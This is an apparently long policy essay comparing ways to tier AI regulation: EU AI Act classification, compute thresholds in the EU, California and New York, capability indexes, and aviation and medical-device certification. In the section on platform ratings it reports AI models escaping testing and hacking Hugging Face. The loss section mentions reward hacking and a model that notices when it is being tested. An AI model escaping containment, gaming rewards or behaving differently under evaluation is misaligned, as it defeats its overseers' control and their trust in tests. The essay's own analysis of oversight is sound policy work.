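- carry out a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
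- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

These exceptions apply only to uses listed in Annex III. A provider of driving software or a medical device can't use them.

The Commission's hiring examples show which software is high-risk. Software that schedules interviews or checks whether a lawyer belongs to the bar is exempt, and so is a program that writes a job description from a recruiter's own list of qualifications. If the program decides which qualifications the job needs, it becomes high-risk, because it affects who can apply successfully. None of the exceptions cover tools that rank applicants.

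It would also fail because a listed system that *profiles* people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. For example, a system that looks for inconsistencies in an employer's past hiring decisions can be exempt if the records are anonymous, but not if it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made the decisions.

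A provider might try to avoid the rules by splitting a ranking tool into modules that each only sort or reformat data. The Commission would treat the modules as one system if their combined output influences decisions about individual people. It applies the same reasoning to AI agents that work together.

Providers decide whether an exception applies. They must record their reasons and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to escape the rules. Outsiders can check these decisions more easily than those made under New York City's law on hiring tools, but the database lists only providers that claim an exception, so a provider that decides its system was never on the Annex III list does not have to register it.

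The Commission has also tried to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk tier by rewording a system's purpose. If a company presents an AI assistant as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission counts those uses as part of its purpose. Ruling out hiring in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's advertisements show a recruiter using the assistant to rank applicants. A company that consistently excludes high-risk uses in all its documents can still keep the assistant outside the tier, but a customer who then adapts it for hiring may take on a provider's duties.

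### Transparency duties and the unregulated rest

Article 50 adds duties that can apply in any tier. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. Providers whose systems were on sale before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking content.

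The European Parliament describes the remaining systems as not regulated, which is nearly true. Companies that provide or use any AI system must take steps to support their staff's understanding of it. The July amendment weakened this duty, which had required companies to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. Other laws, such as those on privacy and product liability, still apply.

| Step | Program that disconnects an overloaded power line | Tool that ranks job applicants | Software that drives a truck or a car |
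|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | No | No | No |
| Safety component of a regulated product | No | No | Yes |
| Listed use | Yes, at a designated operator | Yes | No |
| Exception | No | No | Not available |
| Source of the main duties | AI Act | AI Act | Type-approval law |

### Size hardly counts

The Act's tiers hardly reflect the size of the platform where a system is deployed. Software in one family's gas boiler can be high-risk, even though forecasting software that affects the stability of a whole grid is not. The Commission's draft also counts a translation tool as high-risk if transport staff use it to talk to drivers. A hiring tool is in the same tier whether it is used by a firm that sees 50 applicants a year or an agency that ranks 500,000, although a flaw at the agency could affect 10,000 times as many people.

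The designation of critical operators is a partial exception. Governments have to consider how many people rely on a service, how far other sectors depend on it, and whether there are alternatives. These criteria are close to the measures that suit a networked platform. But an operator is either designated or not, so once a government has designated both a regional water company and a national grid operator, the Act sets the same requirements for their safety software.

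Annex I also reflects danger indirectly, because EU lawmakers tend to require outside checks for riskier or more complex products. The AI Act adopts that judgement without adding its own scale of danger.

A single tier has some advantages. A provider can classify its product before it knows who will buy it, and people applying to small employers get the same protection as those applying to large ones. Size could still determine how often authorities inspect a system or how much evidence they ask for.

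### Harm to rights

The Act covers some harms that a physical rating in megajoules or megawatts would miss. A flawed hiring tool releases no energy and cuts off no one's electricity, but it could keep thousands of disabled applicants out of work. The Commission included hiring because it controls access to a livelihood and because employers know far more about the process than applicants do.

Several other examples in the draft involve no physical danger. Systems that assign children to public schools or decide who is eligible for a scholarship are high-risk. AI that determines a student's final grade is also high-risk, but a tutoring program that only gives feedback is not. The classification depends on whether the output affects the student's later education or career, which is a sensible measure of severity even though it has no unit of measurement.

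The definition of harm potential is broad enough to include such cases, but the rating would need different measures. A regulator could count the people a system evaluates and assess how much they could lose and how easily someone could reverse a mistake. On that basis, the hiring agency would rate much higher than the small firm.

These harms would be much harder to put on the same scale as deaths and blackouts, because someone would have to decide how many unfair rejections are as bad as one fatal crash. The Act avoids this comparison by keeping separate lists. The Commission counts only physical harm in the infrastructure category, while most other categories mainly concern rights. A platform-based scheme could likewise rate each system separately for physical harm and harm to rights, and use the higher rating to set its tier.

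### Whether people can apply the categories

The appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, tested the categories in 2023, before the law was final, by trying to classify 106 AI systems used in businesses. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% to be low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The Commission had expected between 5% and 15%. Most of the doubtful cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

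In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), computer scientists and lawyers classified AI products and projects from a German database. Hauer and colleagues found that the Act would regulate only about 30% of them, and that it was often unclear whether a provision applied. Neither sample was representative, so the two studies are weak evidence about how many systems are high-risk, but better evidence that informed people struggled with the Act's wording.

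Both studies used early drafts of the Act. The final law has the exceptions in Article 6(3), and the Commission's guidelines now give examples in the areas that caused trouble. Some of these examples settle doubts, so an employer can tell that a tool for ranking applicants is high-risk and one for scheduling interviews is not.

The infrastructure examples are less helpful, because the same program could easily fit two that are classified differently. Both describe AI that detects anomalies in data from operating an electricity grid. It is high-risk in one example because it supports decisions on critical functions such as grid stability, but not in the other, because a human operator checks the anomalies and the system only informs the decision.

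Maintenance software is similarly hard to classify. The European Commission lists detecting worn parts as a safety function if neglecting them could directly endanger people and the infrastructure. Yet it excludes predictive maintenance in its examples for roads and gas pipelines, reasoning that other safety measures would still work. Careful engineers could disagree about whether those measures are good enough, and the provider has either the full set of duties or none of them depending on the answer.

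A useful study would have several lawyers and engineers separately classify systems from the same descriptions, then measure how often they agree. If they agreed on hiring tools but not on grid software, the Commission would know to rewrite the grid software examples.

### The postponed dates

The July amendment delayed the duties for uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the Commission published its long-requested guidance in the same week that the deadlines moved.

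The European Union said it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were late. The European Parliament records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management. Some delay was reasonable, because companies would otherwise have had to prepare without the standards they were supposed to follow.

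But waiting for standards doesn't make the categories clearer. A standard helps a provider build a high-risk system properly once the provider knows the system is high-risk. The amendment didn't change the Annex III list, and its new definition of a safety function doesn't settle the two grid examples. The final guidelines could settle them, but a court would not have to follow the guidelines. If the Commission leaves these cases unclear, companies will be as unsure in December 2027 as they would have been in August 2026.

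The delay also exempts more systems from the new duties. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Selling a single unit before the deadline also exempts later copies of the same model, so a company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and go on selling it unchanged for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Frequent updates will probably bring many commercial systems under the rules too, but this depends on which changes count as significant.

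### Canada's score and South Korea's list

Canada uses a score for automated decisions by its federal government. Before a department puts a system into service, it has to complete the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a questionnaire of about a hundred questions. They cover matters such as the kind of decision, the data, and how long the effects would last and how easily they could be reversed. The department's score, as a percentage of the maximum, gives one of four levels:

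| Score | Level | Typical effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | Brief and reversible |
| 26–50% | II | Short-term and probably reversible |
| 51–75% | III | Lasting and hard to reverse |
| 76–100% | IV | Permanent |

The effects include harm to people's rights, health and economic interests, and to the environment. The scheme therefore grades non-physical harm by severity, which the EU's single high-risk tier doesn't do.

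The assessment takes 15% off a system's score if the department earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards such as consultation and data checks. For example, a program for deciding benefit claims that scores 58% would fall to about 49%, moving from Level III to Level II. A human must make the final decision at Level III, but the program can decide alone at Level II. Documenting enough safeguards could therefore remove the human from decisions whose effects are just as hard to reverse as before. Canada's deduction is the same size for every system that qualifies, unlike the graded reductions in SORA, the drone method.

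The Canadian rules don't cover private companies, so they don't apply to a truck or a commercial hiring tool. The score would also be hard to extend to these systems, because many of its questions concern government decisions about individual people.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is closer to the EU's design. It lists areas of use that include energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring, loans and student assessment. A system in one of these areas counts as *high-impact* only if it could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. Companies assess their own systems and can ask the science ministry to confirm the result. The government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines, so there is little enforcement to judge the law by.

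The second condition lets Korean officials consider how much harm a system could do, so a grid forecast that could cause a blackout would be easier to include than under the Commission's draft. But the law has no higher tier for greater harm, so if a self-driving truck and a self-driving car both count as high-impact, the same duties apply to both.

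## Adding a capability threshold

A public chatbot stays outside the AI Act's high-risk uses as long as its provider consistently excludes them, and a chat window would rate low in harm potential as a platform. Legislators who want to cover the chatbot's underlying model have mostly relied on compute thresholds.

### Counting the operations

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. It contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Making one prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations each. This gives a simple approximation:

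training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about two-fifths of California's threshold of 10²⁶.

An inspector can check such a figure against the hardware. Meta reported 30.8 million hours on chips that can each do at most about 989 trillion operations per second, and said it used 38% to 43% of that maximum. That comes to 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 10% to 25% above the formula's result. The difference hardly matters for Llama, but it would matter for a company that reported 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under a threshold of 10²⁵.

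The formula must count only the parameters used in each prediction. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. For its 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Counting all the parameters would wrongly give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold.

Developers now follow this *pretraining* with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards good attempts. Producing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token and learning from it takes another six, so this stage can add a lot of computation. California requires developers to add the computation used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to that of the original run, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier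 Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The EU also counts the computation used to generate artificial training data.

### What the laws attach to each figure

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its general-purpose model passing the EU's threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice may come before training ends. The Commission then treats the model as posing *systemic risk* unless the provider can show otherwise. The provider has to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

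The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Annex XIII to the Act lists what officials should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, available tools and reach. Officials presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users there, and they also consider the number of registered end users. A fairly ordinary model could qualify on reach if its failure would disrupt thousands of companies at once.

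California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers *frontier developers*, meaning anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the National Law Review. They must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which an analysis by the California State Assembly describes as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The framework must explain whether and how they manage these risks, but the law doesn't require them to meet any particular safety standard. According to the legislative summary in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from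 their own internal use of the models.

| Law | Compute line | Other condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | None | Notice, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Transparency reports and incident reports; for large developers, a published framework and summaries on internal use |
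| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours |

New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, groups it with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the three creates a licensing system for models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, whose comparison runs to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law.

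### The dispute of 2024

The case for compute lines rests on experiments with language models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, found that a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as training compute rises. Each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by about 11%. Models with lower loss also tended to do better at tasks such as answering exam questions.

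Heim and Koessler relied on this relationship in 2024 when they proposed compute as a first filter, followed by capability tests. Cohere For AI, then the research arm of a company that sells language models, published a sceptical primer the same year. The primer drew on *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, the head of Cohere For AI, who argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Hooker pointed to small recent models that outperform much larger, older ones, and wanted thresholds that are updated as the field changes and combine several measures of risk.

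Both sides could cite DeepMind's Chinchilla and Gopher models. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. By the formula, Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Gopher took 5.0 × 10²³. Compute was a much better guide to capability than the number of parameters, which would have ranked Gopher four times higher. But DeepMind also got a clearly better model from almost the same compute by training a smaller model on more data.

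### Where compute stops tracking capability

Improved training methods are the best measured source of drift. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's published methods and public data from 2019 to 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. By 2025, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute to get the same result, an improvement of 1.9 times a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ about three and a half years later.

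Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold, so the exact rate may not carry over to large models. The rate may well be too low for 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, found that loss at OpenAI had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years, though more compute could explain part of the acceleration.

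*Distillation*, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer skip much of the expensive work. In its 2025 paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek tried two ways of improving an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47% on a mathematics competition for school students after reinforcement learning, and 73% when trained instead on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The smaller model's training total doesn't include the cost of building R1. A bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a cost above $5 million.

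As Ansari objects, the training total also misses capability that users add after training. A model that falls below the threshold at release could become more useful for an attack a year later just because users let it make a hundred attempts and keep the best one.

Specialised models break the link in another way, because they can be dangerous in one field while using little compute overall. Training the protein model ESM3 (2024) took about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The revoked US executive order allowed for this with a second threshold, a thousand times lower than its main one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That was sensible, but officials can set such a threshold only if they already know which field is dangerous.

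### Kaplan's disclosure

The most serious challenge so far to the laws' figures came on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan, now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published the loss of its Claude models since 2023. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably less. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

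The count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. So the company didn't reach the low figure by leaving out a stage that California includes. But the claim covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to the post that Anthropic's largest may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

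Under SB 53, Anthropic is a frontier developer if even one of its models exceeds the compute threshold. It would then have to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, because its revenue is far above $500 million, but it would have to publish transparency reports only for the models above the threshold. Anthropic already publishes long reports on its major models, but it could stop doing so for the smaller ones without breaking this rule. A rival that kept every training run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations would have no obligations under the law, even if it had the best model in the world.

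This would defeat much of the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence about AI risks for later policy, and companies the law doesn't cover supply none. New York's law takes effect in January with the same figure, so it will have the same gap.

The EU is in a better position because its threshold is lower. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is at half of California's threshold but five times the EU's. Anthropic hasn't published totals for individual models, so some of those that took "considerably less" could be below 10²⁵ too. The Commission could still designate them, but it would have to justify each designation separately instead of relying on a presumption.

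California can respond through its Department of Technology, which must review the definitions every year. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the first recommendations. Under the criteria in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on all three criteria, but measures that track capability more closely are a poor fit because most are available only once a model exists.

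### A lower line

The easiest change would be to replace 10²⁶ with 10²⁵, as Anthropic has urged since June. Anthropic also used the lower figure in a draft federal bill. The investor David Sacks objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Sacks has a point about cost. At 40% of its maximum speed, one of the chips Meta used would need about 7 million hours to do 10²⁵ operations. At $2 an hour, that comes to $14 million, which many start-ups can raise, and better chips will keep lowering the price. California's revenue condition would spare most of these start-ups the heavier duties. It would also spare a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has nothing to sell yet, so research spending would be a better second condition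 than revenue.

The bigger weakness of a lower line is that it would go out of date in the same way. At the rate Patel and Han measured, a new figure of 10²⁵ would be as loose in three or four years as 10²⁶ is now. A legislature could write a yearly reduction into the law, but it would have to guess the rate.

### Loss and capability indexes

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss to pace themselves. Each company would agree not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms, and a company can measure it before reinforcement learning starts.

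Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but doesn't want a limit based on it alone, since it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The figures 机器之心 reports for four OpenAI models show how large those gains can be. Lower loss is better, and the capability score combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
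| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A rule that applied below a loss of 0.89 would cover GPT-4.5 but miss the two stronger models. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning.

Loss would also be easy to manipulate. A developer could change the last phase of pretraining to make the loss look worse without harming the finished product. Kaplan also worries that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's audits of four related models, the smallest had a misalignment score of 3.19 and the largest 2.67, where lower is better. This is weak evidence that more pretraining is safer, because the largest model was also the best at noticing when it was being tested,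 and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

A more basic obstacle to using loss as a legal threshold is that OpenAI measures it on a private sample of its own code, so its figures can't be compared with Anthropic's. Regulators would need a common sample that no developer had seen, and would have to keep it secret for years.

The capability score in the table is Anthropic's version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks on one scale and comes from the research group Epoch AI. A threshold of 135 would include GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 and exclude GPT-4o, which is the right order. Cheating would also be harder, because a company that wanted a low score would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

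Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals, so a rise from 130 to 140 need not mean the same improvement as one from 140 to 150. This is a serious problem for measuring how fast AI is improving, but a legal threshold only needs a measure that puts models in roughly the right order. Testing conditions are a bigger worry for a regulator. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public one, and a difference like that could easily move a model across the threshold. An index is also an average, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well they answer questions about pathogens.

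### Testing for the danger itself

To test for dangerous capabilities, an evaluator might give the model a computer with a known security flaw and see whether it breaks in, or compare how novices do on a laboratory task with and without the model's help. The developer decides beforehand which result will require stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's draft bill would go further and let the government block a model, but only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). This threshold comes close to rating a model by its harm potential. That is the right thing to assess, but someone would have to estimate the damage before it happened, for a model that people might use anywhere.

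The tests are also better at showing danger than safety. If a model breaks into the computer, it clearly can, but if it fails, the evaluators may have given it the wrong tools or too little time. Developers used to deal with this by pointing to hard benchmarks that their models were nowhere near passing. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how this argument has weakened as models approach the top of those benchmarks, including METR's measure of how long a task an AI can complete. A score near the maximum doesn't show how much more a model can do. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities they track are getting harder to measure.

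Regulators will therefore find it hardest to clear the models they most need to judge. A reasonable rule would put the burden of proof on the developer, so that the stricter duties apply by default when tests can no longer establish a meaningful upper limit on a model's capabilities.

### Counting all of a company's compute

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Companies use it for experiments, generating artificial data and reinforcement learning as well as for the final training run, but the laws count only the compute that goes into a particular model. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the prices used above, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $140 million, or about 1.4% of that. Much of the rest goes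 on serving customers, but the comparison suggests that a single run may reveal little about a company's research.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would limit a company's total spending on making models more capable. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than let capability research pass as something else. Officials would have to audit how companies categorize their work, which is much harder than reading a total. Anthropic proposes to publish some of the relevant figures itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its compute.

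A company's total compute works better as a trigger for testing than as a limit. Heim and Koessler's two-stage scheme fails if the first stage misses a model, because nobody then has to run the second. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that this could already happen at 10²⁶. A law could close the gap by requiring any company above a certain total to test its most capable models, however much compute each took to train. It could also keep 10²⁵ as a second trigger that requires only notice and a first round of tests, so that the low threshold would cost a start-up little.

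### What a platform rating cannot reach

A capability threshold can apply before a model is deployed on any platform. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own models escaped from testing in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer had deployed the models, and no sector regulator would have had a reason to inspect the test. A duty that began when training passed a compute threshold could have required OpenAI to write a plan for containing the models and have someone outside the company read it.

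According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the law in force. SB 53 defines a reportable incident separately from its compute threshold, and loss of control over a model generally counts only if it kills or injures someone, so a better measure of capability would not have made the incident reportable. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has since asked California to strengthen it.

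A capability threshold also helps address misuse. Suppose 10,000 companies build customer service tools on the same model, and that model can give useful help with a biological weapon. A platform regulator would see each tool as harmless. The model's provider can train it to refuse such requests, or can screen requests across all the tools at once. If the developer plans to publish the model's parameters for download, the only chance to act is before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

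### Small models in dangerous machines

Compute thresholds miss most of the systems that a platform rating would put at the top. Suppose a utility trains a program with 50 million parameters to switch power lines, using 10 billion readings from its network. If each reading counts as a token, the formula gives 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the EU's threshold is about three million times higher. Knight Capital's order router would also fall below the threshold, because it involved no training.

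SB 53's drafters knew that their threshold was incomplete. The law's findings, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), state that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation. That warning still concerns foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses, and the utility's program would not be a foundation model at any size.

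The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out many of these harms. Knight's loss of $460 million was less than half of SB 53's $1 billion threshold, and a truck crash that killed five people would reach only a tenth of its threshold for deaths. These laws are meant for rarer and larger disasters. Even if a freight company used a frontier model to drive its trucks, the model's transparency report would not have to mention stopping distance, and the same report would cover a robotaxi that used the model.

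Lowering the compute threshold enough to cover the grid program would not be sensible. One modern AI chip can do 3 × 10¹⁸ operations in about two hours, so the rule would also apply to any student who rented one for an afternoon.

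## Matching duties to tiers: what sector regulators do

Many of the small programs that fall below compute thresholds already have a regulator. Aviation authorities examine flight computer software, and bank supervisors ask about credit models, regardless of how much computation went into them. Tiers have an effect only through the duties attached to them, and these regulators have also spent decades deciding what to require of the most dangerous systems.

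### Seven duties and their limits

| Duty | What it does well | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Finds failures that are common or that engineers can stage | Reveals little about rare failures; needs repeating after updates |
| Prior approval | Stops a dangerous system before it can hurt anyone | Delays good systems too; needs skilled officials |
| Independent review | Catches mistakes the builders have overlooked | Experts are scarce, and reviewers may go easy on a company that pays them |
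| Human supervision | Catches slow, visible errors | Wages; people miss errors that are rare or fast |
| Insurance | Pays victims and rewards careful companies with lower premiums | Insurers need claims data; losses can exceed the policy |
| Incident reporting | Shows patterns across companies | Comes after the event; companies may under-report |
| Means of shutdown | Limits how long a failure lasts | Stopping can itself be dangerous |

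A regulator can make any of these duties stricter for a higher tier. A company in a low tier might test its own system and report serious accidents within a month, while one in a high tier might have to use outside testers and report accidents within a day.

How well people can supervise a system depends heavily on where it is deployed. A forester can check a tree-trimming plan, but nobody could have reviewed Knight Capital's trades as they happened, and its staff didn't read the e-mails about the error. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a manufacturer that relies on the crew to deal with a failure should verify that the warning appears, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time.

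Shutdown also differs by platform. Grid operators can switch off a faulty program and run the network by hand, if they have stayed in practice. A driverless truck that stops in a freeway lane creates a hazard, so it needs a way to reach the shoulder.

The switch itself can also fail without anyone noticing. For hidden failures that a manufacturer can't design out, the FAA accepts a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure could go unnoticed. By that rule, a shut-off device that fails once in 100,000 hours would need checking at least every 100 hours.

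### Aviation: one in a billion

The FAA sets the allowed probability of a failure according to how severe its worst effect would be. A separate industry standard, DO-178C, uses the same severity classes to decide how carefully a company must develop the software. The company must meet a set of objectives, which include tracing each requirement to a test. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) gives the number of objectives at each level.

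| Worst effect of failure | Allowed chance per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Checked independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: more than one death | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major: distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor: discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 2 |
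| None | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents once happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them. The hundred was a guess, but anyone who disagrees with it can repeat the calculation with a different number.

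The FAA requires that a catastrophic failure be unlikely and that no single failure can cause one. It treats several failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so if two flight computers run the same AI model, their failures might count as one. A grid regulator could apply the same rule to backup systems from one supplier.

Software needs separate treatment because it doesn't wear out like a pump. Its mistakes are there from the first day, and a complex program has too many possible states to test them all. The FAA therefore expects more rigorous development when a failure would be more severe, and it expects a company using DO-178C to meet every objective for the software's level.

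The number of objectives hardly changes from Level C to Level A, but the number that someone independent must check rises from 5 to 30. The tests also become more thorough. Suppose a program applies the brakes only if the aircraft is on the ground and the wheels are turning. Level C requires tests that run every instruction, and one test with both conditions true does this. Level B also requires a test in which the brakes stay off. Level A requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own, which takes three tests. With ten conditions instead of two, Levels C, B and A would need 1, 2 and 11 tests respectively.

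These duties take a lot of effort, but the amount can depend on how a project is run. Umer compared two similar aerospace projects and found that the one developed in short cycles took 76% less effort per requirement than the one that followed a traditional plan, while still meeting the Level A objectives. Two projects are too few to show how much effort other companies would save.

*Bounding the Black Box*, the paper that criticised AI laws for never defining acceptable risk, credits the standard with an extraordinary record, reporting no commercial crash that investigators have attributed to a failure of software certified under it. This depends on treating the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as failures of design rather than software. We can also learn little about AI from this record. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, and a single input can run every instruction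 in the program while revealing almost nothing about how the network will treat the next input.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, holds that using AI must not lower the level of safety expected in aviation, so companies must supply additional evidence. In response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aircraft. The Act is supposed to work this way for products it leaves to existing approval law.

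The FAA also varies its limits on failure rates by type of aircraft. Its 2011 guidance for small planes allowed a catastrophic failure about once in a million flight hours in the lightest single-engine class, a thousand times as often as in an airliner. A faulty autopilot could kill everyone on board either plane, but the airliner carries far more people.

### Medical devices: three classes

US law puts medical devices in three classes according to the controls needed to make them reasonably safe and effective. Class I includes simple products such as bandages, and most can be sold without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most Class II devices need clearance, which manufacturers usually get by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III includes devices that keep people alive, such as pacemakers, and these generally need full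 approval based on evidence from clinical studies.

In the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA's standard fee was $24,335 for a Class II clearance and $540,783 for a Class III approval, about 22 times as much. A company's own costs probably rise more steeply between the two classes, since a clinical trial can cost many millions.

Nearly all the AI devices on the FDA's public list have come through the Class II route, which is a fairly weak test of a new kind of software. The US Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that clearing a device by comparing it to an older one mostly doesn't evaluate whether it is safe and effective. If the older device was never tested thoroughly, a close match to it is little evidence that the new one is safe or works.

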